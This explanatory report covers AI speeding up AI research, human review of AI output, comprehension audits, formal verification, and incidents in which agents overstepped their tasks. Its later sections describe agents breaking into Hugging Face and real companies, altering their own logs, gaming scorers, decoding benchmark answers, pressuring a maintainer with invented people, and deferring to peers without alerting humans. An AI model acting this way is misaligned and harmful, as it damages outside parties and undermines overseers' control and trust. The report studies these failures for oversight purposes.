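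Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. METR ruled out computing used to train the models, but Tadepalli is concerned with research computing, which a company has good reason to expand when AI makes its researchers faster. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress only 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and computing makes it four times as fast.

This disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since the company may have wanted the extra computers only because AI had made its researchers more productive. But it affects forecasts, because if much of the acceleration depends on buying more computers, it could fade when purchases slow, even if the agents keep improving.

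AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If the two had contributed equally in the past and compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
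2. Software progress itself depends on both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the current figure is ten times.

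Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, surprisingly close to the tenfold speedup in Cotra's comparison. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

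The amount of code Anthropic produces supports a smaller number. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that the eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Both sides of the debate can use Cotra's estimate. A tenfold increase in researchers' speed would be extraordinary, and further increases could compound. But if it takes a tenfold increase to double the pace of progress, frictions already absorb most of the gain.

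### What readers can't check

Anthropic's redactions make it hard to tell whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear obstacle to research speeding up further in the coming year. This is probably the finding most relevant to whether the loop will stall, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also couldn't publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or details of Anthropic's forecasts.

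Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

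The assessment was less reassuring than the risk report Anthropic had published in August. The public version of the report described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought Anthropic should have described this as roughly two.

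The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. Anthropic wrote in a filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

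METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

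### Whether research judgement is a lasting barrier

Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to automate. In Anthropic's tests on past research sessions, Claude's next step was better than the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had made a weak choice, but in only about 20% of 127 cases where the choice was strong.

A model with these results would often replace a good idea with a worse one if it ran a project alone. How much this would slow AI progress depends on where progress comes from. If a few exceptional decisions matter most, the 20% figure suggests a serious barrier. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If so, much of the work would consist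 of avoiding detours and fixing failures quickly.

Research could speed up greatly even if people still chose its direction. If choosing the direction took 5% of the time and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law. But the human share of the work might grow, because someone who used to choose between three experiments a week might have to make sense of three hundred results.

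Models may also get better at judging research. Anthropic notes that they used to fail at explaining jokes and then became good at it, and suggests that research taste could follow the same pattern. The comparison is encouraging but weak, since models can learn about jokes from a great deal of human writing, while the value of a research direction may become clear only after months of work. Chan and colleagues cite more direct evidence, a 2025 study in which AI systems were in some situations more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Companies could also train models on their records of thousands of past experiments, including the failures.

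AI's lack of research judgement is a real barrier today, but there is little evidence that it will be permanent. Anthropic doesn't know whether current training methods can produce the judgement of a great researcher. In the first of its three scenarios, they can't, and progress levels off until someone finds a new approach. The company considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

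### Forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel previously expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

Mathematics may be a misleading guide to the pace of AI-run development, since a computer can check a proof without running an experiment. AI research is easier to check than most science, but it needs computing power and time for training. Even a model that was the best mathematician in the world could have to wait three months to find out whether its training method worked.

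The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Patel are forecasting somewhat different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but Erdil still considers an explosion within about two years a real possibility.

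Extrapolations from company data give the earliest dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automated research and found that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizons and find that by mid-2028 AI would complete research projects lasting several months. Cotra writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year on a "naive extrapolation" in which the acceleration compounds. These calculations assume that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the trend suggests, an assumption disputed by those who expect a stall.

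Forecasters who knew the field well have recently underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but not to assume the next forecast will also be too slow.

### Losing control without an explosion

People could lose control of AI development even if progress never accelerated again. Suppose a team can properly review 100 changes to its software each day. Its agents increase their output from 100 changes a day to 800 and then stop improving. Even at that constant rate, seven out of eight changes go live without a proper review, and the team's knowledge of its own system becomes more out of date every week.

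The other routes to losing control don't require an explosion either. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI does enough work more cheaply than people, which could happen over decades. Flaws that models pass to their successors can accumulate over ten generations, whether those take ten months or ten years. A slower pace gives developers more time to find the flaws, but this helps only if they still have the expertise and keep looking.

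Anthropic expects major changes even if AI's abilities stayed at their current level. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Finding vulnerabilities had been the slow part of the work, but now repairing them was. A pause in AI progress would have given the people doing the repairs more time, but they would still have had more than ten thousand to make and check.

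## Whether people can still check what AI builds

AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than people can confirm they are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them by October. At that pace, roughly 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years even if the scanning stopped.

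Ordinary code has the same problem. As Anthropic's staff submitted more code, human review became what the company calls "a new bottleneck". A company in this position can hire more reviewers, slow down, let AI do the checking, or check less.

### How much time a reviewer has

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for each workday of its research staff. If the staff had done nothing but review the agents' work, they would have had about 2.6 hours for each agent-workday (an eight-hour day divided by 3.1). At Anthropic's ratio of six to one, the time is 80 minutes, and at 30 to 1 it would be 16 minutes.

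People also have to plan projects and instruct the agents, so the real figures are lower. Someone who oversees 30 agents and reviews for a quarter of the day would have four minutes to check each agent's day of work. But an agent may spend seven hours on approaches that fail and produce a twenty-line change, which is quick to read. Understanding those lines can take much longer, because their effect depends on the rest of the software. In a 2013 study of code review, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

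Reviewers in open-source projects already write fewer comments per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues studied public projects from 224 organisations involved in AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 rate on changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% on changes that showed signs of it.

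Reviewers seem to have spread a similar effort over much more code, rather than working less. Nearly three times as much code, with 46% as many comments per line, comes to about 1.3 times as many comments in total, though this calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups. Better code also attracts fewer comments. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline in comments per line only as a sign that attention may have fallen.

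The share of changes that another person reviewed at all held up better. It stayed near 80% for changes with no detected AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. The main exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automated tools to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, or around 40% counting only projects active throughout. These figures don't cover the private code of the leading AI companies, where agents do more of the work.

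### Which work needs a careful reader

How closely people should review an AI's work depends on how much damage an error could do, whether anyone would notice it, and whether they could undo it. If an agent gets an axis wrong on a chart for one meeting, somebody will probably notice, and the mistake does little harm. An error in the program that prepares training data may go unnoticed until it has affected a finished model.

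Sorting work this way can save a lot of time. Suppose 27 of the 30 agent-days in the example above went to work like the chart, and two minutes is enough to check each. Checking those 27 takes 54 minutes and leaves the reviewer almost 2.4 hours for each of the other three, nearly as much as at a ratio of 3.1 to 1.

It is hard to know which three matter. A repair that widens a helper agent's access to a database may be one line long and look like routine maintenance. If AI does the sorting, it also determines what people see. A company can guard against this by having someone read a random sample of the work that the AI labelled as low-risk.

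People would also need to review less if agents made fewer mistakes, which Chan and colleagues think could happen. They also think that automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight, but that companies might instead use the time to improve AI's capabilities, which would create more to oversee.

### What happens to the reviewers' skills

A reviewer has to know what a mistake looks like, and engineers have traditionally learned this by writing code. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer use. Chan and colleagues apply this argument to AI research, suggesting that researchers who no longer work directly with their systems could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

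The most relevant evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin (2026), who ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI brought these developers no significant gain in efficiency on average and impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which are the skills a reviewer needs. Because the developers were acquiring a skill, the results apply most directly to junior staff and don't measure how quickly experienced engineers lose skills they already have. The effect on beginners may matter more in the long run, because today's experts learned to program without these tools but their successors may not.

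An earlier study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of the content, were less mentally engaged and felt less ownership of the result. Writing essays is very different from building software, but an Anthropic employee described a similar experience to the company, saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

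People also tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. This gets worse as the machine improves. Suppose a reviewer reads ten changes a day from an AI agent. If one in ten contains an error, the reviewer finds about one a day and has good reason to stay alert. If the agent improves until only one in 200 does, the reviewer finds about one every four working weeks, spends the rest of the time approving good work, and becomes more likely to miss the errors that remain.

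In a 1996 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A company could apply this by making one person accountable for each important change, as long as that person also had enough time to read it.

Code that is easy to follow would also help by making each change easier to review, though it wouldn't reduce the number of changes. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues'. By May 2026, they considered the two about equal, although they didn't all agree.

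### When AI reviews AI

An AI reviewer can read every change within minutes and doesn't get bored. Agents' logs also make their work easier to audit than a person's, as Chan and colleagues point out.

The evidence for automated review at Anthropic is its retrospective analysis of claude.ai incidents, in which Claude would have found about one in three of the underlying bugs. The company's people had already missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been an improvement, though two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the analysis is weak evidence of how well one copy of Claude catches the mistakes of another. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which would take up some of the human time that automated review is supposed to save.

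If a company produces eight times as much code and harmful bugs rise in proportion, an added reviewer that catches a third of them would still let through more than five times as many as before. To keep the number constant, it would have to catch seven out of eight.

Adding a second AI reviewer helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses one serious flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first with the same instructions, it may miss nearly all the same flaws, so close to one in ten would still get through. A company can reduce the overlap by using a model from another developer or by giving the reviewers different things to look for. All of this assumes that the AIs make only honest mistakes, but agents sometimes hide what they have done.

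Companies also use AI monitors to stop agents while they work. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A company with a very good AI reviewer may still have no employee who understands the software. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that people there have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, in which people step in only for exceptions. In the fourth, which the company is working towards, Claude would start most of the agents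 itself. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite both posts, observe that neither stage includes a check on whether any person understands the work.

People may not need to check what AI builds. Chan and colleagues compare AI oversight tools to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. A program called a compiler translates the developer's code into those instructions, and almost nobody reads the result. This loss of understanding has done little harm, although rare compiler bugs still cause subtle problems.

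But a compiler translates instructions that have an exact meaning. An agent asked to "make the login service more reliable" has to decide what that means, and may decide that some security check causes too many failures. Somebody then has to judge whether it chose sensibly, and a reviewer that shares the agent's assumptions is badly placed to do so.

### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anyone at a company still understands what it is building. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The work might consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and whoever directed it and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

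The team learns about the audit shortly before the meeting, too late to study for it. During the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, its members can use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors look for understanding that the team had when it approved the work. The standard has three tiers:

| Tier | What the team has to show | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
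| Deep understanding | A thorough grasp | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work |
| Familiarity | Good knowledge and appropriate care | Key findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | No more than the field in general understands | The model's internals, the root causes of its behaviour |

The third tier exists because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. For the other subjects, at least one team member must be able to answer questions about every important aspect. A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until the team had remedied the failure. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything.

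Auditors would examine only a sample of the work, so they wouldn't need to keep pace with the agents. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* randomly chosen audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Seventeen audits would give a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of projects would fail, but it would take 90 if only one in twenty would. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general decline in understanding than at finding a single team that has lost track of its project, unless the auditors already have reason to suspect that team.

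Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company yet. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature, and their two worked examples are fictional cases that Claude drafted. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to get the auditors started. It would measure, among other things, whether auditors agree on their ratings at least 90% of the time. The company would not have to stop any work, whatever the results. If the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy.

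The auditors' independence is another weak point. There are only a few leading AI companies, and outside auditors currently work with them largely by invitation, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose access. Bodkin and colleagues would like regulation to eventually require the audits, and auditors would then no longer depend on an invitation.

A team could also pass an audit and still have built something dangerous. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of understanding, and a team that knows its code well can overlook a flaw in it. An audit can show that the people approving the work are capable of judging it, but they still have to find the flaws themselves.

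### Proof as a substitute for reading

People could avoid much of this reading if AI had to prove that its code was correct. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would prefer such a proof to human review, and would then prefer AI's code to handwritten code. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. AI then writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Rocq, that the program meets the specification. The proof checker rejects any wrong step, so it doesn't matter how often the AI made things up along the way.

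Formally verifying software used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

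Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. They turned 239 of these tests into exact statements about the compiled programs. Claude then had to prove that each program would exit normally for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

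No person could have reviewed the proofs. They run to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Rocq, a proof assistant, checked them. While working on the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library.

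The guarantee applies only to a simplified model of a computer, in which each program runs on its own as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V chip. Most servers and PCs use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two security firms believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program of this kind running on Linux. The restriction to RISC-V may therefore be temporary.

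A more lasting limitation is that a proof covers only the property that someone specified. A login program could be proven never to crash and still accept every password. Errors like this are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they break the unwritten rules for how a piece of software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Sometimes the rules are written down. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard, but few of a company's own programs have such an exact standard.

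AI can also write the specification, but then somebody has to check it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires the answer to be zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it, and the proof that it does so is valid.

Experiments by Vempaty and colleagues show that a program can be called "verified" when very little about it has been checked. They had Claude Opus 4.7 use another group's published method to solve short programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of exercises, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% included no guarantee about their result, and only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues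 don't consider this a defect of the method, since its instructions didn't call for such guarantees. They also note that a guarantee written directly into a program can be meaningful without a separate specification. Still, the 99.1% figure can't be taken as the share of programs that were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, in which every proof must refer to a specification that another AI agent wrote. On two further sets of exercises, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, although the tests can't rule out others. These were small exercises with clear instructions, and the specifications for a large system would probably leave out more.

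In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore argue that proofs now take so little effort to produce that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if clients believe this, but the Dafny results also support the claim. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Cherny had Claude express one of Anthropic's own code libraries in formal languages and got 16 bug-fixing changes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it shows that the code is correct.

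Proof still makes checking easier when the important property can be stated briefly. A reviewer with 16 minutes can't read a day of an agent's code but could read one sentence, such as "no agent gains access to a database unless a named person has approved it". If every change to a company's login service had to come with a proof that this rule holds, an agent couldn't gradually widen other agents' permissions while making routine repairs. The programs that check permissions, keep logs and shut agents down are good candidates for proof because they are fairly small and their owners can state what they should do.

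Much of AI research can't yet be checked by proof, because people can't state its requirements precisely enough for a proof checker. A proof can show that a training program meets its specification, but not that the training texts will produce a model that accepts correction, or that an experiment was worth running. For those questions, people still depend on experiments and on reviewers who understand the work.

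## Whether AI agents stay within their assigned tasks

Reviewing an agent's finished code may reveal nothing about what else the agent did while writing it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. Anthropic, a British government institute and Epoch AI later reported smaller incidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

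The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AI can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do.

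About 95% of the agents behind the break-in ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with stronger safeguards.

On July 8, an agent with a task it considered impossible left a request for help on a service that the agents' sandboxes shared, and other agents answered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

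Most of the attacking agents were looking for information about how ExploitGym scored their answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening, and the attack did not raise their scores.

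The same mistaken belief led agents to try to alter the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. The alterations were all small and easy to spot. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

One agent became a coordinator, though nobody had put any agent in charge. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments traceable to the coordinator. The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment, including ways to call a halt and veto a plan, but didn't always follow these rules.

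The agents did limited harm to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for systems including its internal messaging. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

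Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the break-in three days later. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its systems on July 19. The next day, the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the attackers.

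### Incidents at Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in all. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have internet access, because Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other and left a connection open.

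In the most serious case, agents in four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, Claude published a harmful package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour before the registry removed it.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this progression somewhat encouraging, but warns that three incidents under different conditions are not a controlled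 comparison.

*Incident Report*, published in August by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

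In November, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reported three events from the previous month. Agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs had probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. The test was an alignment evaluation, which examines how models behave rather than how well they can hack. Such evaluations sometimes tempt models on purpose, so the events are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work.

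### How often it happens

A few reports give the number of runs as well as the number of incidents:

| Test | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests, all models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI's challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI's challenge, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Mythos 5's 21% rate at AISI is about 5,000 times Anthropic's overall rate. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if it had no reason to try. AISI gave its agents one very hard challenge and an open connection, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 21% rate is therefore a poor guide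 to how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere.

OpenAI has said only that it launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If it launched 20,000, then 6% of them used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack, and the shares would be smaller if it launched more. But among 533 agents METR looked at that were active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined.

BrowseComp, a test unrelated to hacking, asks models to find obscure facts on the web. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (ypyl, 2026) summarises Anthropic's finding that the model reached answers in unintended ways 0.24% of the time as a single agent and 0.87% of the time when several agents worked together. In one case it deduced which test it was taking and decoded the hidden answers. Such cheating is much less serious than breaking into a company, but it is more common than the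 intrusions in Anthropic's review.

Even a very low rate produces many incidents if agents do enough work. A company running a million agent sessions a day would have about 43 incidents daily at a rate of six in 141,006. The true number would probably be lower, because real sessions are mostly less provocative than hacking tests, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it. According to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by September. That figure shows the size of the investigation, but calculating a rate would also require the total number of runs.

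Other companies' models have shown the same behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the break-in became public. In October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described agents running MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get round restrictions on websites while taking public benchmarks. The volunteers did not establish that any agent had succeeded.

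### How cheating spreads between agents

The jump from a few percent to more than 90% suggests that agents strongly influence one another. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because most of the agents that found the message board had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. But the timing also suggests influence, since METR found that participation in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board once one of them had shown that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

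In BrowseComp, answers reached in unintended ways were also more than three times as common when several agents worked together. A group may try more approaches, so this doesn't prove that its members learned from one another.

If agents do learn from one another, a company that tests them one at a time will underestimate how often they cheat when they work together. Suppose each agent cheats on 1% of its tasks when alone. A manager who gives one task each to 1,000 agents might expect about ten of them to cheat, but if the agents can see one another's work, those ten could lead hundreds more to do the same.

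The records from July show agents deferring to one another. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems, but when a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation. This deference could also restrain agents. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and apparently dropped the idea when another agent objected.

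Agents in a group may also be less likely to report a problem. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people in a crowd who each assume that somebody else will act, and METR found something similar in the July records. It found between three and six agents that had considered telling a person what was going on, but none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but METR found no sign that any of them alerted a human.

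OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That could stop agents from taking orders from one another, but wouldn't by itself make them report what they see.

### Three explanations

Agents might go beyond their tasks because they seek power, because they pursue their assigned goals too zealously, or because test designers made mistakes. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

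If agents had a drive for power, they would collect access they didn't need, try to keep it after finishing their work, and hide from people who might take it away. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 66 had a broader interest in obtaining shared equipment or credentials. Several wrote about increasing what the whole group could do.

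But 97 of the same 100 wanted information about the scorer. Their concealment was also mostly aimed at the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people. The agent that had become a coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the company and the test, but this is weak evidence because its run ended soon afterwards. Some agents gave up their chance of passing so that the others could learn how the scorer worked, which would be strange if they wanted power for themselves, though less so if they wanted it for their group.

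An agent that pursues its assigned goal too zealously would cause the most trouble when the permitted route is blocked, and more trouble the longer it keeps trying. OpenAI found both patterns. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

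OpenAI's training had rewarded this kind of persistence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also thinks agents learned to contact one another from training in which they were supposed to collaborate.

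Many agents stopped working on their assigned goal and took on the group's projects, sometimes with no benefit to their own task. Eagerness to achieve the assigned goal therefore doesn't fully explain their behaviour. OpenAI lists this adoption of other agents' goals as a separate cause, alongside cheating, persistence and unauthorised communication.

If poor test design is the cause, the trouble should disappear once the tasks are solvable and the rules are clear. Anthropic favours this explanation for its own incidents, which it considers "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been instructed to attack and told that nothing it could reach was real. A person in that position might have done the same, at least at first.

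This explanation fits the other incidents less well. Opus 4.7 kept going after it had recognised a real company. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, but some of them targeted outsiders even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. In the July records, METR found no case of an agent concluding that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Bad design gave these agents the opportunity and a motive, but many of them knew they were going too far.

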